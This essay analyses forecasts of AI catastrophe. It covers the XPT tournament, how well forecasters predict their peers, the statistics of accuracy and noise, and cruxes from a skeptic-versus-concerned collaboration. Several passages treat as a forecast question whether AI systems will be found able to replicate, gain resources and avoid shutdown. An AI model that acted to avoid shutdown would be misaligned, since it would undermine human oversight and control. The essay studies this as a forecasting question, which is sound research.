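In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the XPT participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from all sources. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* gives the figures for extinction from any cause by 2100. Superforecasters in the top fifth at predicting others' views put it at 0.4%, while those in the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the top fifth put it at 1.1% and the bottom fifth at 32%.

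Hadshar reports medians for AI in particular:

| Event by 2100 | All superforecasters | Best fifth of superforecasters | All AI experts | Best fifth of AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

The best peer predictors among the experts were closer to the superforecasters than to the other experts. There were only five of these top predictors, so one or two people could have changed their medians a lot.

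Superforecasters had higher peer scores than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts together a lot, which may explain their advantage. This can't fully explain why people who predicted their peers more accurately tended to give lower risk estimates, since that was also true within each group.

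Matt Clancy suggests in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* that people who predict others' forecasts well plausibly understand their opponents' arguments best. If so, that's a reason to listen to them. But the later stages of the tournament showed participants other people's forecasts, so they could also learn the other side's numbers without understanding the reasons for them.

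Another explanation is that people overestimate how much others think like them. In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues report that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. Skeptics may well have underestimated those forecasts, but that would have hurt their scores less.

Suppose the true median is 0.38%, and everyone's guess about it is pulled 30% of the way toward their own view. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.01% guesses 0.27% and misses by 0.11 percentage points. A worrier who puts it at 10% guesses 3.3% and misses by 2.9 points. The worrier's error is 26 times as large, even though they are equally biased, because a forecast can be much further above 0.38% than below it. (Scoring the errors as ratios would narrow the gap.) If everyone's guesses also include some random error, people at or below the median will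 all do about equally well, so the most accurate fifth will come mostly from the skeptical half. If the median had been 80%, extreme skeptics would have had the larger errors.

### Why real outcomes gave a different answer

When the first 38 questions resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between real accuracy and risk estimates. If peer-prediction accuracy were a good substitute for real accuracy, some of its relationship with low risk estimates should have carried over. Let $r_1$ be the correlation between peer-prediction accuracy and real accuracy, and $r_2$ the correlation between peer-prediction accuracy and risk estimates. If nothing else connects real accuracy with risk estimates, the correlation between those two is

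$$r_1 \times r_2.$$

Suppose, with made-up values, that $r_1$ is 0.7 and $r_2$ is −0.4. Their product is −0.28, which would probably be detectable among 169 people. If $r_1$ were only 0.2, the product would be −0.08, which would be easy to miss. The later finding therefore fits better with peer prediction being a weak substitute for known outcomes, at least for questions like those 38.

The two measures also used different kinds of questions. The organizers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030, so peer scores came from the long-run questions on which worriers and skeptics disagreed most. If participants projected their own views onto others, their peer scores were bound to have some relationship to those views. Accuracy against known outcomes was measured on short-run questions, on which the most and least worried participants had made similar forecasts. Peer prediction may draw on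 some skill at long-run reasoning that short-run questions don't measure, but there's no direct evidence of that.

Before any outcomes were available, Hadshar wrote that if forecasters who predict their peers more accurately are also more accurate overall, that would justify giving more weight to the lower estimates. That condition now looks less likely to hold. Correlating the same participants' peer-prediction scores with their accuracy on the 38 questions would test it directly, but the institute's published summary of the 2025 results doesn't include that correlation.

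### The 2025 survey on digital minds

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) found a different pattern in a survey of 67 experts, including AI researchers, philosophers and seven professional forecasters, about computer systems capable of subjective experience, or "digital minds". Two questions asked participants to predict the median answer of people with their own kind of expertise, one about when digital minds would arrive and one about whether the public would believe in them.

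Caviola and Saad combined each person's accuracy on those two questions into a score and correlated it with about 50 other answers. Four correlations were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce two or three. None met the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.001, which is 5% divided by the number of tests.

Three of the four concerned speed. Participants estimated how long after the first digital mind it would take for all digital minds together to have as much capacity for wellbeing as a given number of humans. A negative correlation means that better peer predictors expected this sooner:

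| Number of humans matched | Correlation | p-value | Median of the best quarter of peer predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.18 | 0.22 | 0 years |
| 1 million | −0.29 | 0.04 | 1 year |
| 1 billion | −0.34 | 0.02 | 2 years |
| 1 trillion | −0.37 | 0.01 | 9 years |

Caviola and Saad suggest that such a consistent pattern may reflect a genuine relationship. But anyone who expects digital minds to match a million humans quickly will probably expect them to match a billion quickly too, so the four rows are closer to one result than to four. The difference is also small in places. The median for all participants was about ten years for a trillion humans, just one year more than for the best peer predictors. (The fourth significant correlation, of 0.29, was with expecting more digital minds to claim civil rights.)

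The p-values imply that around 50 people answered these questions. With that sample size, the 95% confidence interval for the strongest correlation is about −0.58 to −0.10, without correcting for the 50 relationships tested. Two peer questions are also very few for telling skill from luck, and the professional forecasters were predicting the median of at most seven people.

Caviola and Saad warn that a good peer score may only mean that someone guessed who else was taking part. Many participants had ties to effective altruism or to online communities that discuss AI safety, and knowing this would have helped someone score well. But people who reported closer ties didn't have better peer scores (the correlation was −0.12 and not significant). This is slight evidence against the idea, but the survey was a poor test of it because so many participants had close ties.

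Better peer predictors were less worried in the XPT and expected faster change in this survey. These findings are compatible, because someone can expect digital minds to multiply quickly and still think AI is very unlikely to cause extinction. Respondents also answered the speed questions on the assumption that a digital mind would exist by 2040. Peer-prediction accuracy had no significant relationship with when people expected the first digital minds to arrive.

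Both patterns might arise because some people's views differ from those of most of their colleagues. In each study the lowest possible answer was zero, and the worse peer predictors tended to give high estimates, of risk in one study and of years in the other. People with unusual views on one question may misjudge their colleagues' views on others, regardless of who is right. The XPT result is decent evidence that the most worried participants misread other people's opinions, but only weak evidence that they overestimated the risk. The digital minds result is a hypothesis that a larger survey could test by scoring many more peer questions and some short-run questions about AI.

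## What a correlation near zero can and cannot show

In the XPT, the correlations between short-run accuracy and long-run risk estimates were all close to zero, and in the AI Digest survey people with short timelines scored almost the same as people with long ones. Accuracy and long-run views might be unrelated, or they might be related in a way that a few dozen noisy questions couldn't reveal. The pace of progress over a couple of years might also have hidden a relationship. Some fairly simple statistics indicate how compatible the results are with each explanation.

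### What 169 people can reveal

A correlation in a sample differs from the true correlation among people of that kind, because chance affects who takes part. When the correlation is near zero and the sample has $n$ people, the 95% interval is roughly

$$\pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}.$$

For the XPT's 169 participants, the interval is ±0.15, so an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.15 to +0.15. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary doesn't say how many participants had usable scores. If only 120 did, the interval would be ±0.18. The range also shifts with the observed correlation. With 169 participants, a correlation of 0.05 would have an interval from −0.10 to +0.20.

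A correlation of 0.15 is weak. If accuracy and risk estimates both follow bell curves and more accurate forecasters tend to be more skeptical, a forecaster in the more accurate half has a 55% chance of being in the more skeptical half. The chance is 60% at a correlation of 0.30 and 67% at 0.50.

A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting a relationship that exists. With 169 people and perfect measurements, the chance of a statistically significant result would be 25% for a true correlation of 0.10, 74% for 0.20, and 98% for 0.30. So if its measurements had been perfect, the XPT would usually have missed a very weak relationship but should have detected a moderate one.

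Smaller groups give much less precise estimates. The XPT had 32 AI specialists, and a correlation of zero among them would have an interval of ±0.35. The interval would be ±0.11 for LEAP's 339 experts if they all answered enough questions to be worth scoring.

### Noise in the accuracy scores

A forecaster's average score reflects both skill and luck. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that each question has a single yes-or-no outcome. It therefore takes many questions to average out the luck and tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one.

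A simple example shows roughly how many questions it takes to tell a better forecaster from a worse one. Suppose every event has a 70% chance of happening, and one person always says 70% while another always says 60%. The better forecaster's Brier score is lower by 0.01 per question on average, but the difference on any one question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. After 38 independent questions, the better forecaster has only about a 75% chance of being ahead. Raising that to 95% takes around 230 questions.

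Reliability is the share of the variation in a measured score that reflects stable differences between people and not noise. Noise in either measure pulls an observed correlation toward zero:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{accuracy}} \times R_{\text{view}}}$$

where the two $R$s are the reliabilities of the accuracy scores and of the long-run views. Suppose the true correlation is 0.30, accuracy scores have a reliability of 0.3, and risk estimates have a reliability of 0.8. The observed correlation will be about $0.30 \times \sqrt{0.24} \approx 0.15$, which is at the edge of what 169 people can distinguish from zero.

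Published studies have estimated how reliable accuracy scores are, but none used questions about AI. Atanasov and Himmelstein randomly split the questions answered by each of 515 people in the Good Judgment Project into two halves of about 21 questions each. The correlation between people's scores on the two halves was 0.74. It was 0.68 when they counted only each person's first forecast on a question, and 0.83 when they counted only the last. They suggest that last forecasts are more consistent because they reflect how much effort people put into updating, which differs reliably from person to person.

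Scores from a later US government tournament were less reliable. Atanasov and Himmelstein report reliabilities of 0.36 for 326 volunteers and 0.54 for 547 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Some of the volunteers had made as few as five forecasts, so there was little to average. By contrast, *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. A test can't explain variance that is only noise, so if this figure refers to ordinary accuracy scores, their reliability was at least 0.75.

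The number of questions accounts for some of these differences. If a single question has a reliability of $R_1$ and the luck on different questions is independent, the average of $k$ questions has a reliability of

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}.$$

Atanasov and Himmelstein's figure of 0.74 implies that one question has a reliability of about 0.12. Five questions would then have a reliability of 0.40, ten would have 0.57 and 38 would have 0.83. The five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey would therefore be a rather poor measure of individual skill, while the XPT's 38 questions would be a good one.

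But the XPT's scores were probably less reliable than 0.83. Participants received random subsets of the questions, so many probably didn't answer all 38. They were also selected for their forecasting records or expertise, and selecting similar people lowers reliability because their skill varies less. Suppose scores in a broad pool have a reliability of 0.8. In a selected group where the standard deviation of skill is half as large, the variance due to skill falls to a quarter while the noise stays the same, so reliability falls to 0.5. The tiny gaps between the XPT's groups suggest that this could be a real problem. Numerical questions may have helped a little, since the size of a miss carries more information than a yes or a no.

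The next table uses the published reliabilities to show what would happen to a true correlation of 0.30 in a study of 169 people. The reliability of 0.8 for risk estimates is a guess.

| Reliability of accuracy scores | A true correlation of 0.30 would appear as | Chance of a significant result | True correlations compatible with an observed zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.16 | 55% | −0.28 to +0.28 |
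| 0.54 | 0.20 | 73% | −0.23 to +0.23 |
| 0.74 | 0.23 | 86% | −0.20 to +0.20 |

The XPT's result rules out a strong relationship between accuracy on these questions and long-run views. Even in the least favorable row, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.27 and reach significance 94% of the time. The result does not rule out a modest relationship, of the size that many known traits have with forecasting accuracy. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's data, tests of reasoning ability had a correlation of 0.27 with accuracy. If long-run views were related to skill that closely, the XPT could have missed it.

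*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* gives an example of noise hiding a relationship. The researchers had a language model rate the written reasoning behind more than 55,000 forecasts for sixty patterns, such as the use of statistics on similar past events. The combined rating had a correlation of only 0.19 with accuracy on a single forecast, but 0.51 when the researchers averaged each person's forecasts and ratings over a season. Someone who looked only at single forecasts might have concluded that good reasoning hardly matters.

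### Questions that resolve together

These reliability calculations assume that luck on one question is independent of luck on the others. Bosse and colleagues warn that correlated questions reduce a study's statistical power, and questions about AI benchmarks are a clear example. If language models improve faster than expected, a forecaster who underestimated the score on one benchmark has probably underestimated the scores on others too.

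Suppose a forecaster answers $k$ questions, and the luck on any two of them has a correlation of $\rho$. The average is then only as informative as the average of this many independent questions:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

Four AI benchmarks with a correlation of 0.6 between them give about as much information as $4/2.8 \approx 1.4$ unrelated questions. Adding more benchmarks that depend this heavily on the general pace of AI progress barely helps, because the effective number of questions can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is about 1.7 here.

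Treating the XPT's four AI outcomes as independent gave odds of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' view over the superforecasters'. If the outcomes have an average correlation of 0.6 with each other, they are worth about 1.4 independent ones. A rough correction is then to raise 65 to the power of 1.4/4, which gives odds of about 4 to 1. The 0.6 is only an illustration, but Epoch AI reports that AI systems' results on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate closely with their results on the other three benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, perhaps because one underlying capability drives all five.

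The XPT's questions covered a wider range of topics, so the average correlation between them was presumably much lower. But even a low correlation matters when there are many questions. With an average correlation of 0.05, 38 questions provide as much information as about 13 independent ones, and with an average of 0.10, as much as about eight.

Something similar can happen with people. XPT participants spent months in teams, and teammates may have ended up with similar short-run forecasts and views on risk. Suppose each team had 17 people, and the correlation between teammates was 0.2 for accuracy scores and 0.25 for risk estimates. For the correlation between accuracy and risk, the $\rho$ in the formula is the product of these, 0.05. The 169 participants would then count as about 94 independent ones, which widens the interval from ±0.15 to ±0.20.

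Shared luck also makes accuracy scores look more reliable than they are. If a researcher randomly splits one year's AI questions into halves, people who expected fast progress will do well on both halves in a fast year and badly on both in a slow one. The halves will agree closely, and the researcher may mistake consistent optimism for consistent skill. Comparing different years is a better test. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* reports a correlation of 0.70 between seasons, but for geopolitical questions, and Atanasov and Himmelstein cite only 0.37 and 0.44 for forecasters' leaderboard ranks. Scores on AI benchmark questions may be less consistent from year to year than either.

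### Optimism about progress as a shared cause

Noise mostly hides a relationship that exists. A shared cause can also create one that has nothing to do with skill. Someone who expects AI to advance quickly will tend to give high forecasts for next year's benchmarks, a short timeline and perhaps a high estimate of the risk. (Optimism here means expecting fast progress, whether or not the person welcomes it.)

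Three hypothetical forecasters understand AI equally well but differ in optimism. Each predicts how many percentage points a benchmark score will rise in a year.

| | Fay | Gus | Hana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast rise | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| Error if the score rises 45 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Error if the score rises 30 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Error if the score rises 15 | 25 | 15 | 5 |

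Of the three forecasters, the one who thinks catastrophe is fairly likely is the most accurate after a year of fast AI progress, and the one who thinks it very unlikely is the most accurate after a slow year. Asking them about ten similar benchmarks wouldn't help, because the results on all ten would depend on the same year's progress.

More generally, let $o_i$ be how far person $i$'s forecast is above the group's average, and let $s$ be the surprise, meaning how far the outcome is above that average. The person's squared error is

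$$(s-o_i)^2 = s^2 - 2s\,o_i + o_i^2.$$

The $s^2$ is the same for everyone, and the $o_i^2$ penalizes forecasts far from the average in either direction. Only the middle term treats optimists and skeptics differently, and whom it favors depends on whether $s$ is positive or negative. If forecasts follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the correlation between accuracy and optimism is

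$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{\sigma^2/2 + s^2}}.$$

Suppose progress beats the average forecast by half a standard deviation, which makes the correlation between accuracy and optimism 0.58. If optimism has a correlation of 0.5 with risk estimates, and nothing else connects accuracy with risk estimates, the correlation between accuracy and risk estimates will be 0.29. This correlation would be −0.29 if progress had fallen short by the same amount. Either result would probably be statistically significant in a study of 169 people, even though the forecasters and their abilities would be the same in both cases.

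If the surprise is close to zero, the correlation will be too. The AI Digest survey was close to this case, since benchmark results fell on both sides of the median forecasts. We would therefore expect people with short and long timelines to be nearly equally accurate, even if one group understood AI somewhat better.

Epoch AI's p-value of 0.39 for that comparison accounts for chance in who took the survey, but not for chance in how fast AI progressed in 2025, which was the same for every respondent. A survey of 40,000 people would have measured the difference between the groups in 2025 very precisely, but a single year is still close to a sample of one for judging whether people with short timelines generally forecast AI better.

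The direction of the surprise can change within a single survey. OpenAI announced o3 while AI Digest's survey was open, and for FrontierMath, higher forecasts tended to be more accurate among people who answered before the announcement and slightly less accurate among those who answered after it.

Several upward surprises in a row are harder to attribute to luck than one. AI beat the typical forecast on the XPT's benchmarks, in AI Impacts' 2022 survey and on many of LEAP's questions. If upward and downward surprises were equally likely and independent, four in a row would all be upward one time in 16. Enough of them would make it reasonable to conclude that the forecasters who expected faster progress knew something about the pace of AI. But these surprises aren't independent, since a boom that lasts several years can produce all of them, and predicting the pace correctly is only part of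 predicting the danger correctly.

Scoring people on which benchmarks they expect to improve most can separate knowledge from optimism. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecasts implied rises of 27 points on Cybench and 33 on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual rises were 47 and 26. Someone who expected the larger rise on Cybench had noticed something most respondents missed, however fast they thought AI as a whole would move. Subtracting each person's average optimism before scoring would reward this knowledge. It would also discard whatever the optimists knew about the overall pace, so it makes sense to report scores with and without this adjustment.

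### Adding climate technology and rare disasters

In the XPT, AI advanced faster than participants expected and green technology advanced more slowly. Whether this removes the effect of optimism depends on the kind of optimism participants have.

Forecasters who expected fast progress in every technology would have scored better on one subject and worse on the other, so the effects could cancel. If forecasters were optimistic only about AI, the climate questions would have diluted the effect but not cancelled it. For example, if accuracy on a set of AI questions had a correlation of 0.29 with risk estimates, averaging those scores with equally variable scores on unrelated climate questions would lower the correlation to about 0.2.

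Any cancellation also depended on luck. If green hydrogen had become cheap ahead of schedule, general optimists would have looked skilled on both subjects, and mixing the questions would have strengthened the false signal. Adding a second technology is better than relying on one, but it gives a study something like two independent observations, not 38. The mix of questions also varied between people in the XPT, so an optimist who happened to get more AI questions would have scored better than an equally able optimist who got more about hydrogen.

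The questions about rare disasters probably had the opposite effect. Suppose the true chance of some attack within two years is 4%, and a worried forecaster says 4% while a skeptic says 1%. There is a 96% chance of no attack, in which case the skeptic gets a better Brier score, 0.0001 compared with 0.0016. The worried forecaster does better on average only because of the other 4% of cases, when the worried forecaster scores 0.92 and the skeptic scores 0.98.

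Standardizing the scores enlarges small differences between forecasters. If nearly everyone gives a probability between 1% and 4%, the spread of scores is tiny, and dividing by it makes a gap of 0.0015 between two scores count as much as a large gap on a question about mathematics benchmarks. Many of the XPT's resolved questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. People who give low probabilities to disasters in the next two years probably also tend to give low probabilities to disasters by 2100. In a period with few disasters, that alone would produce a correlation between short-run accuracy and skepticism about long-run risk.

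In the XPT, skeptics may have scored better on some questions because disasters didn't happen, while worriers scored better on others because AI progressed quickly. These effects could nearly cancel out in the overall correlations, even if neither reflected better judgment. Separate correlations for AI questions, climate questions and rare disasters would show whether this happened.

### How much a track record could change the average

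People often want to know about accuracy because they have a set of forecasts to combine and wonder whether to give the accurate forecasters more weight. The effect of doing so follows from an exact identity. If $w_i$ is the weight on person $i$ and $f_i$ is their forecast, then

$$\frac{\sum w_i f_i}{\sum w_i} - \bar f = \frac{\text{Cov}(w,f)}{\bar w} = r \times \frac{\text{SD}(w)}{\bar w} \times \text{SD}(f)$$

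where $r$ is the correlation between weights and forecasts. For example, suppose three people put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 5% and 30%, and their track records earn them weights of 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The plain average is 12%. The covariance of weights and forecasts is −4.8 percentage points and the average weight is 1, so the weighted average is about 7.2%. Weighting matters a lot here because the people with better records gave much lower forecasts.

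When the correlation $r$ is small, weighting barely changes the average forecast. With a correlation of 0.1, weights whose standard deviation is half their mean, and forecasts with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average moves by $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 15 = 0.75$ points, so an average of 10% might become 9.25% or 10.75%. At a correlation of 0.15, the edge of the XPT's interval, it would move by only 1.1 points. By comparison, the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters were ten points apart on the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

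More drastic weighting has a larger effect. If accuracy has a correlation of 0.1 with forecasts and follows a bell curve, counting only the most accurate quarter of forecasters would move the average forecast by about 1.9 points, but it would also ignore the other three-quarters based on noisy scores.

This calculation can use the observed correlation without correcting for noise in the scores, because anyone weighting people by accuracy has only their measured scores to use. Better measurement might reveal a stronger relationship and make weighting more worthwhile. If the true correlation were 0.23 but the observed one were zero, weights based on perfect knowledge of skill could move the average by 1.7 points, assuming the same spread of weights and forecasts.

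Skill can matter on long-run questions even when weighting forecasters by accuracy barely changes the average forecast. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 5%, and that the more accurate half of a group says 3% or 7% while the less accurate half says 0% or 10%, with equal numbers giving each answer. Accuracy and forecasts have a correlation of zero, and any weighting by accuracy leaves the average at 5%. But someone who consults one person from the more accurate half will be off by two percentage points, rather than five with someone from the other half. This difference appears in the spread of each half's answers but not in their averages. A narrow spread might also mean, however, that the accurate forecasters had all made the same mistake.

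## Which short-run questions bear on long-run AI risk

Researchers would learn little about AI risk from even a perfect measure of short-run accuracy if worried and unworried people had made nearly the same forecasts, or if the questions had little to do with the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects to find better questions, but the best ones so far would be expected to settle only a small part of the dispute.

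### When two camps make similar forecasts

Suppose people who are concerned about AI give some event a 50% chance, and skeptics give it 40%. If the event happens, the odds shift toward the concerned camp's picture of AI by the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\frac{0.5}{0.4} = 1.25.$$

If it doesn't happen, they shift toward the skeptics by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2.

In 2023, a group concerned about AI put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a group of skeptics put it at 0.12%. An onlooker who trusts the two camps equally would put it at about 10%. If the event happens, the onlooker gives the concerned camp 56% of their trust, and their estimate rises to about 11%. Even this small rise depends on the generous assumption that whichever camp is right about the event is also right about the risk by 2100.

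Asking more questions helps less than one might expect. If ten independent events of this kind all happen, the odds in favor of the concerned camp are $1.25^{10}$, or about 9 to 1. But by the concerned camp's own forecasts, there is only about one chance in a thousand that all ten will happen. If five of the ten happen, which is what that camp expects on average, the odds are

$$\frac{1.25^5}{1.2^5} \approx 1.23.$$

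At that rate, it would take about 110 independent questions to reach odds of 9 to 1. It would take more if the questions were correlated. Ten AI benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.6 independent questions, so even ten successes out of ten would give odds of only about 1.4 to 1.

A question is therefore useful only if the camps make very different forecasts on it, or if its answer would change the long-run views of people in at least one camp.

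### Eleven skeptics and eleven worriers

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an eight-week search for such questions in April and May 2023. The search was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify the evidence that would change their minds.

The organizers picked 11 skeptics from the XPT, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and they had stood out for explaining their forecasts well and working well with others. The organizers also wanted a concerned camp of 11 people likely to give a figure above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and recruited AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Several of these recruits also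 had strong public records on short-run questions, so both camps included accurate short-run forecasters.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, and between calls they argued on an online forum. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

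Participants and organizers proposed about 250 ideas for cruxes, or questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger dispute. The organizers turned the most promising ideas into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and four that they spent about an hour on. All but one would resolve by about 2030.

Eight weeks of argument changed the estimates very little. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments or the public had begun to respond to AI risk, which had little to do with what the skeptics had told them. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because people in each camp could summarize the other camp's best arguments much as that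 camp did.

The organizers chose participants for their disagreement, so the participants' views are much further apart than typical forecasters' views would be. If short-run questions could explain why people disagree about AI risk, that connection should therefore have been visible in this group.

### Value of information

To compare cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated each question's value of information, which is how much a person expects their view to change once they learn the answer. In one of their examples, Alice puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI system will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. Her estimate of the risk will rise to 28% if that happens and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't.

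On average, Alice expects to end up where she started:

$$0.35 \times 28\% + 0.65 \times 15.7\% \approx 20\%.$$

If Alice's beliefs are consistent, the estimate she expects to hold after learning the answer must equal her current one. If she expected the answer to raise her estimate on balance, she should raise it now. Value of information therefore measures the expected size of the change, regardless of direction. Alice has a 35% chance of moving by 8 percentage points and a 65% chance of moving by 4.3 in the opposite direction, so she expects to move by about 5.6 points.

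Percentage points are a poor measure for skeptics, though, because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the risk and still counts as only a tenth of a point. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure instead. If $C$ is the event in the short-run question and $U$ is the catastrophe, then

$$\text{VOI} = P(C)\,D\big(P(U|C),P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } C)\,D\big(P(U|\text{not } C),P(U)\big)$$

where

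$$D(a,b) = a\log_{10}\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_{10}\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

$D$ is the improvement a person expects in their forecasting score, on a logarithmic scoring rule, from replacing an old probability $b$ with a new one $a$. For Alice it is about 0.0080 if the event happens and 0.0027 if it doesn't, so the value of information is

$$0.35 \times 0.0080 + 0.65 \times 0.0027 \approx 0.0045.$$

That number is hard to interpret without comparing it to the most Alice could learn. If she knew for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, the value of that information would be about 0.217. The short-run question has 2.1% of that value, which made it a strong question by this project's standards.

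The same consistency requirement limits how far skeptics can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% can't assign more than a 0.6% chance to seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 20%, because 0.6% of 20% is 0.12%. But someone who puts the risk at 20% could consistently think there is an 80% chance that they will end up at 0.12%. If the two camps expect to converge, it is mostly because the concerned camp expects to become less worried.

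### The best question would close about 5% of the gap

The question that most reduced the disagreement between the camps asked whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could make effective plans to replicate themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory.

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much the answer would narrow the disagreement for each of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The pair in the middle of the ranking, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael, gave these estimates of the risk:

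| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question resolves | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't by the end of 2030 | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance that evaluators would find the abilities, and Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into a single probability of about 22%. The expected gap after the question resolves is then

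$$0.22 \times 30.3 + 0.78 \times 19.2 \approx 21.6,$$

about one point less than before. They put the reduction at 5.35%, using a logarithmic measure of disagreement. In plain percentage points it is a little under 5%.

If evaluators find the abilities, both Blake and Yael will become more worried, but Yael's estimate will rise much further, so the gap between them will widen. They expect to converge only because the abilities will probably not appear by 2030, which would somewhat reassure Yael.

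The effect varies a lot between pairs. The same question would remove an expected 23% of the disagreement between two other participants, Flint and Riley, while some pairs would end up further apart. Even people in the same camp disagreed about what a positive result would mean. Some concerned participants thought it would be a bad sign, but others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

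These figures also depend on people knowing how they will react to future events, and there is some evidence that they don't. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to have little effect on their risk estimates, but some lowered their estimates during the project because of policy developments. The organizers also asked what people's estimates would be if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. The median concerned participant said 37% after about ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour's. Because these answers are so unstable, 5% is a rough guide to how much the best crux would help.

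### Telling the camps apart without changing their minds

A question can show which camp forecasts better even if it is irrelevant to long-run AI risk. The next table shows how far each outcome of five events by about 2030 would shift the odds between the camps, based on the median probabilities each camp gave.

| Event | Concerned | Skeptics | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
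| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid deactivation | 25% | 1% | 25 to 1 for the concerned | 1.3 to 1 for the skeptics |
| The US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 8 to 1 for the concerned | 4.5 to 1 for the skeptics |
| AI can assemble a detailed model car from instructions | 20% | 5% | 4 to 1 for the concerned | 1.2 to 1 for the skeptics |
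| AI reliably writes more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | 1.1 to 1 for the skeptics | 1.2 to 1 for the concerned |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 2 to 1 for the skeptics | 1.1 to 1 for the concerned |

The question about testing separates the camps well whichever way it resolves, but the median participant in each camp said the answer wouldn't change their estimate of AI risk. The answer would be evidence about which camp better understands American AI policy. That helps in estimating the risk in 2100 only if skill at forecasting policy carries over to forecasting catastrophe.

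The coding question is closer to the benchmark questions in the XPT and the AI Digest survey, and the camps barely disagreed about it. Rosenberg and colleagues found that near-term economic growth and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes. This helps explain why forecasters' accuracy on benchmark questions has been so weakly related to their views on risk.

Economic growth over a longer period did separate the camps. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in some year by 2070, while the median skeptic gave 2%. Every concerned participant gave a higher probability than every skeptic. But participants disagreed about what such growth would mean for AI risk. Ten of the 22 thought it would point to higher risk, eight to lower risk and four to no change. Some argued that people could probably control AI that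 was economically useful, while others argued that such AI would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Growth this fast would clearly favor the concerned camp's growth forecasts, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement about danger.

### A mathematics question that may already have come true

The mathematics question asked whether AI would be responsible for solving an unsolved problem on David Hilbert's 1900 list, an unsolved Millennium Prize Problem, or the Collatz conjecture. According to Todd's comparison of LEAP forecasts with events, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026. The question resolves as a yes only if a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy judges that someone found the key pieces of the solution by prompting an AI system.

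The skeptics had thought a yes twice as likely as the concerned camp did, so a yes would shift the odds toward the skeptics by a factor of two. People who worry about AI don't always expect faster progress than skeptics do. But one question that people answered in about ten minutes is very weak evidence about either camp.

A yes should also make the concerned participants only slightly less worried about risk and the skeptics only slightly more worried, if both groups correctly predicted how they would react. The median concerned participant put the risk at 20% if AI solved such a problem and 23.75% if it didn't. The median skeptic put it at 0.12% if AI solved one and 0.10% if it didn't.

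As with LEAP's questions, early results will overrepresent events that happened, because most of the other cruxes can't resolve "no" until their deadlines around 2030. A few depend on conditions at the deadline, such as whether at least 15% of Americans will name AI as the country's most important problem in a Gallup poll at the start of 2030.

### Asking experts for better questions

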